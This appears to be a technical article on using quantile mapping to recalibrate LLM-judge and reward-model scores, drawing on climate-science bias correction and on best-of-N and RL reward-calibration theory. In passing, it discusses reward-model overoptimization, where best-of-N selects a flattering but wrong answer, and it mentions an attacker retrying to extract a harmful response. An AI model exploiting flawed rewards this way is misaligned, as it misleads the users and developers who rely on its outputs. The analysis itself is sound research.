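Quantile mapping makes the optimal policy easier to compute when the mapped rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. For most rewards, the constant that makes the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one is hard to estimate. For these uniform rewards, it is the average of exp(u/β) over u from 0 to 1, which equals β(e^(1/β) − 1). Here β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

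During training, the distribution of new scores can also change from step to step. *Dr. Seg* (2026), which trains models that interpret images, keeps a queue of recent values for each measure of accuracy and replaces each new value with its percentile in the queue. This puts all the measures on one scale, so the most variable one doesn't dominate the total reward. However, because the reward is relative to recent outputs, the same accuracy receives a lower reward if those outputs have improved.

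### The least movement that matches two distributions

Many ways of assigning reference values to responses would produce the same histogram. Of these, the increasing map changes the scores least. This is a result from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

The proof needs only two scores, a < b, and two target values, c < d. Let the cost of a move be the squared distance. Sending the lower score to the lower target costs (a − c)² + (b − d)², and crossing the assignments costs (a − d)² + (b − c)². Crossing is more expensive by

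2(b − a)(d − c),

which is always positive. Undoing a crossing therefore lowers the cost, and the only assignment with no crossings left is the sorted one. In the worked example, sending 2.0 to 0.3 and 2.6 to 0.9 costs 5.78, and swapping the targets costs 6.50. If the cost is plain distance, both assignments cost 3.4. The increasing map is still the cheapest in that case, but others can tie with it.

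The lowest possible average distance is called the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two distributions. For the five scores it is (2.0 + 1.6 + 1.7 + 1.7 + 2.0)/5, or 1.8 points. The increasing map preserves the model's entire ranking, including its mistakes, so moving the scores as little as possible is a good reason to choose this map only if the ranking is worth keeping.

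### Earlier uses in exams and climate science

Exam designers use the same map, which they call equipercentile equating, and Subasic and colleagues present their method as an adaptation of it. If 31 marks on a hard version of an exam and 35 on an easier version both fall at the 70th percentile, equating treats the two scores as equal.

Equating scores on two versions of an exam is well justified if the same students sit both. If different students sit each version, the two groups have to be equally able. Otherwise, equating adjusts for a difference between the students as if it were a difference between the exams. Correcting a judge with human ratings resembles the case where the same students sit both versions, because each response has a judge score and a human rating. Correcting deployment scores without labels is like equating scores from two different groups without knowing whether they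 are equally able.

A long climate simulation isn't meant to reproduce the weather on a particular day, so climate scientists can't pair simulated days with observed days and fit a regression. They use quantile mapping instead, which compares the two distributions. Bailey and colleagues fitted maps to simulated solar radiation from 1998 to 2010, using a separate map for each month and location, and applied them to simulations of 2011 to 2015. Before correction, the errors in monthly averages ranged from 66 watts per square metre too high to 39 too low. Afterwards they ranged from 25 too high to 14 too low.

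Mapping each variable separately doesn't correct the relations between variables. Kutsuna, Ishizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies*, applied quantile mapping to five simulated variables covering temperature, rainfall and sunlight. The mapping reduced the error for four of them, including daily maximum temperature, where it fell from 3.4 to 1.4 degrees, but the average error in the correlations between variables stayed at 0.0025.

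### Results on judge scores

Subasic and colleagues at Upwork compared quantile mapping with other corrections on 62,621 judge scores from five datasets: BiGGen Bench and FLASK (varied instructions), HelpSteer2, SummEval (news summaries) and UPHELD (longer conversations). The four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. The team fitted a separate correction for each combination of judge, dataset and quality being rated, tested it on the held-out 30 percent of the data, and ran each set-up three times.

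Their method, streaming quantile matching, updates the map after every labelled response. On a five-point scale, this requires only a running count of how often the judge and the human raters have given each rating. The table below gives medians across the combinations. Exact match is the share of responses whose corrected score equals the human rating. The values for uncorrected scores are calculated from the gains the team reports.

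| Correction | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36–0.37 | 0.42 |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| The same, using rating probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Shift and rescale to match histograms | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Streaming linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
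| Average of nearest labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Quantile matching cut the mean absolute error by 31 percent and the Wasserstein distance by 28 percent, and raised the exact-match rate by 31 percent. Shifting and rescaling improved all three by less than half as much. The difference may not be due to flexibility alone, because shifting and rescaling also used a different measure of mismatch, which doesn't account for how far a misplaced rating is from the right one. Like any increasing map, quantile matching could not improve the judge's ranking of the responses.

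Isotonic regression uses the pairs of judge and human scores directly. It chooses the non-decreasing function g that minimises

Σ (h_i − g(j_i))²,

where j_i is the judge's score for response i and h_i is the human rating. To compute it, take the average human rating at each judge score. Wherever a higher judge score has a lower average than the one before it, merge the two groups, and repeat until the averages never fall. Suppose 20 responses that the judge rated 3 have an average human rating of 3.4, and 40 that it rated 4 have an average of 3.1. Isotonic regression gives all 60 a score of 3.2.

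On these datasets, isotonic regression had a slightly higher exact-match rate than quantile matching, but it left the score distribution further from the human distribution than applying no correction did. It predicts an average human rating for each judge score, and averages vary less than individual ratings. If people give anything from 2 to 5 to responses that the judge rated 4, isotonic regression gives all those responses one score in the middle, which removes the 2s and the 5s.

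Isotonic regression's higher mean absolute error is more surprising, since it takes into account which human rating belongs to which response and quantile matching does not. One possible reason is that isotonic regression predicts averages, which minimize squared error, whereas medians minimize absolute error. If people give 70 percent of a group of responses a 5 and the rest a 3, predicting the average, 4.4, gives a mean absolute error of 0.84, while predicting the median, 5, gives 0.60.

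Quantile matching needed few labels. Subasic and colleagues used a target error of 0.65, the average for the methods fitted once on all the labelled data. Quantile matching came within 5 percent of this target after using about 1 percent of the available labels on SummEval and 9 percent on UPHELD, or roughly 10 and 75 labelled responses per map. The target was fairly easy, since quantile matching's own median error was 0.53. Across all the methods that update as labels arrive, the error was about 9 percent above the lowest in the run after 100 labels, and 5 to 6 percent above it after 200.

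A quantile map on a five-point scale needs little data because it depends on only four cumulative shares for the judge and four for the human raters. With 100 labels, the standard error of each share is at most 5 percentage points. A continuous reward model score is harder to map, especially at the extremes, where the top percentile of a sample of 100 is a single score.

On BiGGen Bench, no method came within 5 percent of the yardstick, however many labels it used. Each item in this dataset has its own rubric, so a single map has to average over many different relations between judge and human scores. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to avoid this by letting the map vary with the input.

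Most corrections helped the two smaller judges the most and Kimi K3 the least. On average across all the methods, correction reduced the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 by 84 percent, to 0.023 points. In an extra test with four even smaller judges, however, correction widened the gap between Qwen3.5-2b and GPT-5 from 0.082 to 0.197 points, perhaps because the team couldn't parse up to 20 percent of that judge's outputs.

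### Problems with the ranking of methods

Subasic and colleagues rank their own method, quantile matching, first, but their paper gives two different counts of its first places. In the results table it comes first in 7 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure, counting ties, while the conclusion reports 11. The conclusion also counts 15 methods where the table has 17, and it lists Platt scaling among the methods that never finish last, although Platt scaling finishes last five times in the table. The conclusion may date from an earlier round of experiments. The ranking is also sensitive to small differences, since the version that uses rating probabilities comes sixth with nearly the same medians.

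The way results were selected may also favor the streaming methods. The team fitted and tested isotonic regression once, but tested the streaming methods on the held-out data repeatedly as labels arrived. A caption for a plot of the same three measures describes the results as "best-checkpoint calibrated". If the team picked those checkpoints by their held-out scores, the streaming methods had many chances to score well, while isotonic regression had one. The paper doesn't specify whether the table uses the same selection.

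The stopping experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of checkpoint could matter. Stopping after 200 labels was about as good as using all of them, so a typical final error is also 5 to 6 percent above the error at the best checkpoint. Raising 0.53 by that much gives 0.56, almost level with the 0.57 for isotonic regression. Subasic and colleagues report that quantile matching still led when both methods had seen all the labelled data, but they show this only as a curve. The lead in Wasserstein distance, 0.26 against 0.40, looks too large for the choice of checkpoint to explain. This lead is also expected, because the method is built to match the distribution.

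### The same map at the end of a rubric

A second team, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), tested the effect of removing the quantile map from a larger scoring system in *RULERS*, later retitled *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. The system turns a written rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items. An LLM judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and supports its decisions with quotations, which a program checks against the text. A ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) combines the results into one continuous score, and the quantile map converts that score to the human scale. The team fitted the regression and the map on 200 labelled examples.

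They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they then removed the map and kept the regression.

| Dataset | With the map | Without the map | Expected without the map, from spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (school essays) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
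| SummHF (summaries) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| WebNLG (descriptions of data) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Agreement fell on all four datasets, although only the drop on WebNLG is clearly larger than the reported sampling error. The last column comes from a short calculation. For numerical scores, kappa equals

2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²),

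where ρ is the correlation between the system's scores and the human ones, and the σs and μs are their standard deviations and means. A well-fitted regression gets the mean right but shrinks the spread to ρ times that of the human scores, so kappa is 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²). Restoring the full spread raises it to ρ. Taking the kappa with the map as an estimate of ρ gives the values in the last column. They are close to the measured ones on ASAP 2.0 and further off elsewhere, but the drops are of similar size. The map may therefore have improved agreement mostly by undoing the regression's shrinkage, without making the system any better at telling good texts from bad ones.

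In the current version of Hong and colleagues' paper, removing the map reduces kappa by 7 to 18 percent, though Subasic and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that removing calibration reduces accuracy by 60 percent. When Hong and colleagues applied the regression and the map to the scores of a judge that reads the rubric and gives one rating, its kappa rose by 0.04 to 0.11. The full system's kappa was still 0.17 higher on ASAP 2.0 and 0.18 higher on DREsS, so on essays the checklist and its evidence checks contributed more than the rescaling did.

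## Which errors remain once the score distributions match?

Suppose that people would rate half of a set of responses 3 and the other half 4, but a judge gives the first half 4s and the second half 3s. The judge's scores and the human ratings have the same distribution, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero. Quantile mapping changes nothing, because it maps 3 to 3 and 4 to 4. Every score is still wrong by one point, and the judge ranks every weaker response above every better one.

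Individual scores can still be wrong when the histograms of judge scores and human ratings match. Suppose half the human ratings are 3s and half are 4s, and the judge scores a share q of each correctly and gives the rest the other score. Both histograms are half 3s and half 4s for any q, but the mean absolute error is 1 − q, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Finding q requires judge scores and human ratings for the same responses. If q is 0, a developer with such pairs would notice that the responses scored 4 have an average human rating of 3, and could swap the two scores. A quantile map can't make the swap, because it uses only the pooled distributions and always preserves order. Isotonic regression uses the pairs but can't reverse the order either, so it gives every response a 3.5 and is wrong by half a point each time.

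Subasic and colleagues report the Wasserstein distance alongside the mean absolute error because a correction can reach a low average error by pulling all the scores towards the mean, which loses the spread of the human ratings. The judge in the example instead matches that spread perfectly but gives every response the wrong score, which shows up only in the error on individual responses.

### The error when both distributions are normal

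Real judges usually fall somewhere between perfect agreement and perfect inversion. Let Q be a response's true quality and S its mapped score, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the distributions match. Let ρ be the correlation between them. If Q and S are jointly normal, then

Q = ρS + e,

where e is independent of S and has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². The average quality of responses with mapped score t is therefore ρt. With a correlation of 0.5, responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and responses that score −2 have an average quality of −1. The errors cancel over the whole pool, but the mapped scores are too high at the top and too low at the bottom, and the conditional error grows with the distance from the mean.

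The mean squared error of the mapped score is

E[(S − Q)²] = E[S²] + E[Q²] − 2E[SQ] = 2 − 2ρ.

A linear regression fitted to labelled pairs would predict ρS instead, with a mean squared error of

E[(ρS − Q)²] = ρ² + 1 − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².

The two differ by (1 − ρ)². These error formulas depend only on the means, variances and correlation, so they also hold for distributions that aren't normal.

| Correlation | Average quality at mapped score 2 | Squared error, matched | Squared error, regression |
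|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

Guessing the mean for every response gives an error of 1.00. Matched scores are no better at a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, and they are worse at lower correlations. Regression never does worse than guessing the mean, provided the developer has enough labels to estimate ρ well.

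Regression achieves its smaller error by shrinking the spread of its predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, they have half the standard deviation of true quality. About 2.3 percent of responses have a quality above 2, but regression predicts a value above 2 for only about 3 responses in 100,000. Matching gives the correct share of responses a score above 2, but many of those responses have a quality below 2. On average, their mapped score is 2.4 and their quality is 1.2.

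*On the Use of “Inflation” in Statistical Downscaling* (von Storch, 1999) uses the same algebra in climate science. Downscaling estimates local weather from large-scale conditions such as air pressure over a region. Regression estimates vary less than the local weather does, so some climate scientists multiplied them by a constant to restore the variance, which they called inflation. Von Storch showed that with a regression slope of a and leftover variance s², inflation raises the mean squared error from s² to (1 − a)² + s². When both variables have a variance of 1, a is ρ and s² is 1 − ρ², which gives the two errors derived above. Von Storch objected that inflation treats all local variation as if the large-scale conditions explained it.

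Von Storch recommended adding random noise to the regression estimate instead. This also restores the variance, but it doubles the squared error to 2 − 2ρ², or 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5, which makes it unsuitable for scoring individual responses. It is more useful for describing groups. Among responses with a mapped score of exactly 1, 28 percent have a true quality above 1. Regression predicts 0.5 for all of them, so it puts none above 1, while regression with added noise puts 28 percent there.

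On real data, quantile mapping can improve the distribution match while increasing the error. When Kutsuna and colleagues applied it to rainfall from their generative model, the mismatch between the simulated and observed distributions fell by about a third, from 0.0034 to 0.0023 on a measure based on KL divergence, but the root mean squared error rose from 5.95 to 6.22. With an older type of generative model, the mismatch fell from 0.0053 to 0.0034 and the error rose from 5.99 to 6.23. But mapping reduced the errors in temperature and sunlight, perhaps because those variables had large offsets to remove and are easier to predict for a given day and place.

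The results for LLM judges fit the normal case less well. In the normal case, regression should also have the lower mean absolute error, at 0.69 standard deviations against 0.80 when the correlation is 0.5. Subasic and colleagues instead found a slightly lower mean absolute error for quantile matching than for isotonic regression, though the five-point scale and the choice of checkpoints may account for that. They didn't report squared error, on which regression has the clearest advantage.

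### Why the ranking doesn't improve

Across all the methods and datasets that Subasic and colleagues tested, the median Spearman correlation between judge scores and human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. The median Kendall correlation stayed at 0.450.

An increasing map keeps the responses in the same order, so it changes neither Spearman's correlation nor Kendall's. Spearman's uses only the rank of each score. Kendall's compares the number of response pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.450 would mean that the judge orders 72.5 percent of pairs as people do. Any increasing correction would leave the other 27.5 percent in the wrong order, however closely the histograms match.

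The guarantee is slightly weaker for maps with flat stretches. A map that turns both 4s and 5s into 4s reverses no pairs, but it creates ties, which can change both correlations a little. The guarantee does not cover linear correlation, because a curved map changes the distances between scores. In the normal case above, ρ is the correlation after mapping.

Some of the corrections that Subasic and colleagues tested could reorder responses, and the medians didn't change for those either. The team concludes that this kind of correction fixes the judge's scale but doesn't change its ranking. However, a pooled median could hide gains on some datasets and losses on others, so the evidence is weaker for these methods than for increasing maps, which preserve order and so need no experiment.

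The median Spearman correlation in the study is 0.494, so the typical judge is close to the break-even point. For normally distributed data, that value corresponds to a linear correlation of about 0.51, which would give a matched score a squared error of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for guessing the mean. Five-point ratings aren't normally distributed, so this is only a rough estimate.

### How mapping can erase a real improvement

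Suppose a new policy writes responses that are truly better by half a standard deviation, and the reward model scores them correctly, so the whole score distribution moves up by 0.5. A random response from the new policy now outscores a random response from the old one 64 percent of the time, and the share of responses that score above 1 rises from 16 to 31 percent. The developer, who has no human ratings of the new responses, sees that the distribution has shifted and maps the new scores onto the old distribution, which subtracts 0.5 from every score. The 64 percent falls to 50 and the 31 percent falls to 16, so the scores no longer show the improvement. The ranking among the new policy's own responses does not change.

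More often, a rise in the average score is part improvement and part scoring error. If scores rise by 0.8, of which 0.5 is real improvement and 0.3 is new upward bias in the reward model, the uncorrected average is 0.3 too high and the mapped average is 0.5 too low. Mapping brings the average closer to the truth only if the scoring error changed by more than the quality did.

There is a case in which unlabelled mapping is exactly right. Let s be the score that a response would have received on the old scale, and let h(s) be the score it actually receives. Two conditions are needed. First, h must be increasing, so that the shift preserves order. Second, the responses' old-scale scores must have the same distribution as the reference data. The share of new scores at or below h(s) is then the share of reference scores at or below s, which gives

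g(h(s)) = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(h(s))) = F_ref⁻¹(F_ref(s)) = s.

The map recovers every old-scale score, including any errors the reward model already made on the old data.

The translated responses that Zhou and colleagues scored come close to meeting both conditions, because only the language changed and the rankings mostly held. Responses from a new policy fit the conditions much less well, because training was meant to change their quality.

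A developer can avoid erasing an improvement by fitting the map before the policy changes and then freezing it. Suppose a frozen map puts a judge's scores on the human scale, the mapped scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, and the average mapped score later rises by 0.5 standard deviations. The true gain depends on what stayed the same after the map was fitted.

| What stayed the same | True gain | Frozen quantile map | Frozen regression | Map refitted to the old scores |
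|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality at each score | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average score at each quality | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Quality itself, while the judge became more lenient | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, the meaning of a score hasn't changed, so each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality. The frozen quantile map estimates twice the true gain, and the frozen regression estimates it correctly. The second row is label shift, where good responses became more common. The judge's scores reflect only half of any difference in quality, so a 0.5 rise in score corresponds to a 1.0 gain in quality. Both frozen corrections understate this gain, and the regression understates it more. The refitted map is correct only in the third row. All three cases produce the same average score, but no correction in the table is right in all of them.

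### The dispute in climate science

Climate scientists were arguing about the limits of quantile mapping before anyone applied it to language models, and much of their disagreement is about what the corrected numbers are for.

*How Suitable is Quantile Mapping For Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?* (Zhao et al., 2017) examines the corrections that weather services apply to rainfall forecasts for the coming season. The services make these forecasts by running global climate models several times to get a range of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues say a correction should remove bias, make the range of outcomes accurately reflect the uncertainty, and make the forecast at least as skilful as climatology, the usual distribution of rainfall for that time of year. They call this last property coherence.

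Climatology is the baseline for a forecast, as guessing the mean is for a judge. Matching the distribution removes the average bias, but it can't guarantee coherence, which means doing at least as well as climatology, because the map doesn't account for whether the forecasts correlate with what happens. In the normal case, a matched single-valued forecast has a larger squared error than climatology if that correlation is below 0.5.

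The conference abstract *Should we use quantile mapping to post-process seasonal GCM precipitation forecasts?* explains why the method can be reasonable for climate projections but a poor choice for seasonal forecasts. Unlike a long climate simulation, a seasonal forecast is about a particular season, so researchers can later pair it with the rain that fell and fit a correction to the pairs. A developer who has human ratings for the scored responses can likewise pair each score with its rating, and matching only the distributions ignores that pairing.

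### Too many extremes in the Harz Mountains

In *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (2013), Maraun tested which errors remain when the distributions match perfectly, using a regional climate model's daily rainfall for one grid box, about 25 kilometres across, in the Harz Mountains of central Germany. For each of 20 rain gauges inside the box, he fitted one quantile map for winter and another for summer, from the simulated rainfall to the gauge's observations. Each gauge's corrected distribution therefore matched its observed distribution by construction.

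Then he averaged the 20 gauges for each day. The corrected simulation had too many days on which the whole area was dry, and it overestimated the heaviest area-wide rainfall by roughly 30 percent. Real storms often soak one valley and miss the next, but in the corrected data all 20 gauges followed the same simulated value, so a wet day was wet everywhere. The gauge at Stiege, on a hill, gets more rain on average than the one at Thale, in a valley. On some real days Thale gets more, but this never happened in the corrected data.

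The same thing can happen when a developer maps one overall judge score onto human ratings of several qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and clarity. Each mapped histogram would match its human counterpart, but a response with a high overall score would get high marks on all three qualities, whereas people often find a helpful answer unclear or a clear answer wrong. If the human ratings of the three qualities have pairwise correlations of 0.4 and standard deviations of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.77. The average of the three mapped scores has a standard deviation of 1, which is 29 percent too large. For rainfall, Maraun advised correcting the total directly if the total is what matters. A developer who needs the average of the three qualities can likewise map the judge's score onto that average.

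Maraun still considers quantile mapping feasible when the observations have about the same resolution as the model, because the map then only has to correct the model's bias, not supply local detail that the model never simulated. Similarly, matching a judge's scores to human ratings adds little error when the scores explain most of the variation in those ratings, so that ρ is close to 1.

### Disagreement over trends

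Quantile mapping also changed the trends in Maraun's data. At Thale, the heaviest simulated winter rainfall came early in the record. The map increased those values by about 80 percent, but increased the smaller values towards the end by only about 30 percent. This made the downward trend in winter maxima steeper by 0.9 millimetres per decade, for no physical reason.

Climate scientists usually fit a quantile map to a past period and apply it unchanged to the future. This relies on what Switanek and colleagues (2017), in *Scaled distribution mapping*, call the stationarity assumption, which they say causes quantile mapping to alter the changes that climate models project. They found that the correction needed at each part of the distribution can't be assumed to stay the same over time. They therefore argue that quantile mapping has no justification for making a projected change larger or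 smaller, and they propose a method that keeps the model's own change. Other climate scientists remove the trend first, map what is left, and then add the trend back.

Preserving the raw change makes sense only if that change is credible. In reinforcement learning, the raw change is the rise in the reward model's average score. Overoptimization can inflate this rise, and a method that preserves the raw change would preserve the inflated part too.

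Maurer and Pierce (2014), in *Bias correction can modify climate model simulated precipitation changes without adverse effect*, agree that mapping can alter the simulated difference in average rainfall between two periods, but report no harm to the average over an ensemble of models. Errors that differ between climate models can partly cancel in such an average, but a developer with only one reward model can't count on that.

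### The case for matching

Bürger defended inflation in a comment on Maraun's paper. By Maraun's account, Bürger held that inflation leaves trends unaffected, and that the criticism relied on a belief that long-term trends must cover large areas. Maraun answered in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling’”* (2014) that trends may well differ from one valley to the next. If the large-scale conditions explain the local trend, a regression slope fitted to each place captures it and inflation exaggerates it. If they don't, the predicted trend was already wrong and inflation makes it larger. This argument depends on the regression relation also holding for changes over time, as in the first row of the table of gains. Under label shift, a regression would understate the change.

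Maraun tested inflation as a forecasting method by simulating 100,000 pairs of predictor and outcome at each of three correlations. He forecast whether the outcome would exceed its 95th percentile, and scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as climatology and negative values are worse than climatology.

| Correlation | Regression estimate | Inflated estimate | Probability from the regression |
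|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Plain regression and inflation give a yes or no, depending on whether the estimate is above the threshold. The third method uses the regression and its residual variance to calculate the probability of exceeding the threshold, and it did best throughout. Inflation did worst, and the gap grew as the correlation fell. Inflation and plain regression tied when forecasting whether the outcome would exceed its median, because stretching the estimates away from the median doesn't move any of them across it.

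Glahn and Allen pointed out in 1966 that inflation increases the squared error, but Glahn later defended it in *Comment on “Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling”* (2016). He agrees that probability forecasts would be excellent if users accepted them. However, many users want one specific value, and for them he considers inflation a workable way to forecast rare events, though not necessarily the best.

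His point is partly right in Maraun's own set-up. With a correlation of 0.5, the plain regression estimate exceeds the 95th percentile about once in 2,000 cases, so a user who waits for it to forecast an extreme will miss nearly all of them. The inflated estimate exceeds the threshold in 5 percent of cases and is right in about a quarter of those. Maraun's score counts a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad, which may not suit someone who needs flood warnings. But a user who can choose the cutoff can get exactly the same alarms without inflation, by lowering the cutoff on the regression estimate from 1.64 to 0.82 standard deviations. Inflation has a practical advantage only when the threshold is fixed and the user takes the forecast literally.

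Matching is also the right aim for questions about the whole pool. Suppose a team wants to know what share of its responses people would rate at least one standard deviation below average. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, the true share is 16 percent, and the matched scores give the same figure. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores and ratings, regression gives 2.3 percent, because it pulls most of the poor responses' scores towards the average. The matched figure is right as long as the human ratings used to fit the map represent the pool, even if the team shuffles the scores among the responses.

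## Which decisions change when scores are remapped?

The effect of remapping depends on how developers use the scores. Accepting or rejecting responses at a fixed threshold depends on the scores' values, while picking the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on the scores' order. Training a policy with reinforcement learning depends on the distances between scores.

### Accepting responses above a threshold

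Applying an increasing map to the scores affects pass/fail decisions only by moving the cutoff on the raw scores. Quantile mapping sets that cutoff so that the usual share of responses passes, even if the score no longer predicts quality. Keeping the share fixed is useful if human reviewers can handle only that many responses.

In the normal case from the previous section, responses with a mapped score of s have an average quality of ρs. A developer who accepts the top 10 percent accepts responses with mapped scores above 1.28. These responses have an average score of φ(1.28)/0.10 = 1.755, where φ is the standard normal density, so their average quality is 1.755ρ.

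| Correlation with true quality | Share accepted | Average quality of accepted responses | Accepted responses truly in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.40 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.88 | 32% |

If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a team that monitors only the pass rate will see no change. To get the average quality back to 1.40, the team would have to accept about 1 response in 150 instead of 1 in 10, and it needs human ratings to find that out.

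A threshold can also be set as a percentile of the scores for each prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure that generates responses until one reaches the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores for that prompt, with a limit of 32 attempts. Without the limit, the reference policy would need 6.7 attempts on average for any prompt. A single raw threshold might accept every response to one prompt and none to another. But the percentile threshold accepts 15 percent of the reference policy's responses to every prompt, even when all of them are bad.

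### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A strictly increasing quantile map preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-N returns the same response with or without it. Such a map therefore can't repair overoptimization in best-of-N sampling. If a flattering but wrong answer has the highest of 64 scores, it still has the highest score after mapping, and only a correction that can reorder responses could keep it from being returned.

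Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how errors in the reward model limit this method. They compare the true reward of the returned response with that of a better policy. Once N is large enough, and leaving out constants, the shortfall is at most

C · R · log(R/ε)/N + √(Nε²).

Here R is the range of the reward and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. C measures coverage and is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's responses. C is large if the reference policy rarely produces good responses.

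The C term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The error term grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as under the reference policy, so the average squared error of the returned response is at most Nε². If a reward model gives its highest scores to a worthless type of response that makes up 1 percent of the reference policy's output, best-of-N returns one 1 percent of the time with a single draw, 10 percent with 10 draws and 63 percent with 100.

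With the best choice of N, the bound on best-of-N's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^(2/3), so if ε falls to an eighth, the bound falls only to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N really is limited to this rate. They also prove that no method using only samples, their probabilities and their scores can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than ε, and they propose a method that reaches that faster rate. It accepts a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the proposed method's accuracy did not decline. Because the proposed method uses the sizes of the scores, a curved map would change its choices.

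The error ε also depends on the scale of the scores, although the response that best-of-N selects does not. A map that brings the scores closer to the true rewards would improve the guarantee without changing any of those responses.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid this mismatch by measuring how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two reference responses is better. No strictly increasing map changes this pairwise error, written ε_pw. They also measure performance by win rate, the share of comparisons with reference responses that the returned response wins. Up to a constant, the loss in win rate is at most

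N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

E_M is the total amount by which the better policy's probabilities exceed M times the reference policy's. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

The two papers differ on best-of-N mainly because win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing response is. If 1 percent of responses are disastrous, they lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, but they can greatly reduce the average reward. Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because people usually supply comparisons, and it is hard to establish the size of a true reward from those. That is reasonable for everyday chat, but less so where a few very bad answers matter most.

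Both bounds describe worst cases because they allow for errors concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Errors are not concentrated this way when score and quality are jointly normal. With a correlation of 0.8, the reward model then puts 20 percent of pairs in the wrong order, so N · ε_pw reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at N = 5. But the average quality of the chosen response still rises from 1.23 with 10 draws to 2.01 with 100.

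Sriraman and Block also propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M. The error term is then M · ε_pw, so it no longer grows with N. With M = 10 and many draws, the rule picks at random from the top 10 percent, and in the normal case average quality approaches 1.755ρ. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so quantile mapping doesn't change its decisions either.

### Why the size of a reward matters in training

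Under the optimal policy, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), so the policy depends on the differences between rewards. A curved map changes some of these differences by a larger factor than others, so changing β cannot reproduce its effect.

Suppose the five deployment responses in the earlier quantile mapping example all answer the same prompt, and β is 0.5. The two highest scores, 2.6 and 4.0, differ by 1.4, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e^2.8, or about 16. Mapping changes these scores to 0.9 and 2.0, which reduces the factor to about 9. The two lowest scores, 1.0 and 1.4, become −1.0 and −0.2, which raises their factor from 2.2 to 5.0. The ranking stays the same, but training now favours the top response over the runner-up less strongly, and the second-worst response over the worst more strongly.

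Balashankar and colleagues replace the score with a response's percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)),

where z is a random response from the reference policy. (This C is unrelated to coverage.) They call it the calibrated reward, but they don't compare it with human judgments, so it isn't calibrated in the sense of matching average outcomes. Its average over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model.

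An increasing map doesn't change a response's percentile among responses to the same prompt, even if the map differs from prompt to prompt. A developer who trains on these percentiles therefore gains nothing by applying quantile mapping first.

The team estimated each percentile from 100 reference responses per prompt, which took about 29 percent of the total training time. With 95 percent confidence, all the estimates for a given prompt are within 14 percentile points of their true values.

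If a developer plans to use best-of-N after training, the percentile is no longer the best reward. The policy's weaker responses matter less because the selection step usually discards them. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues train on e^(10u), where u is the percentile. The top tenth of percentiles accounts for 63 percent of this reward's range, and the bottom half for less than 1 percent. To protect against an attacker who tries several times and keeps the most harmful response, they use −e^(−10u), which makes the lowest percentiles matter most.

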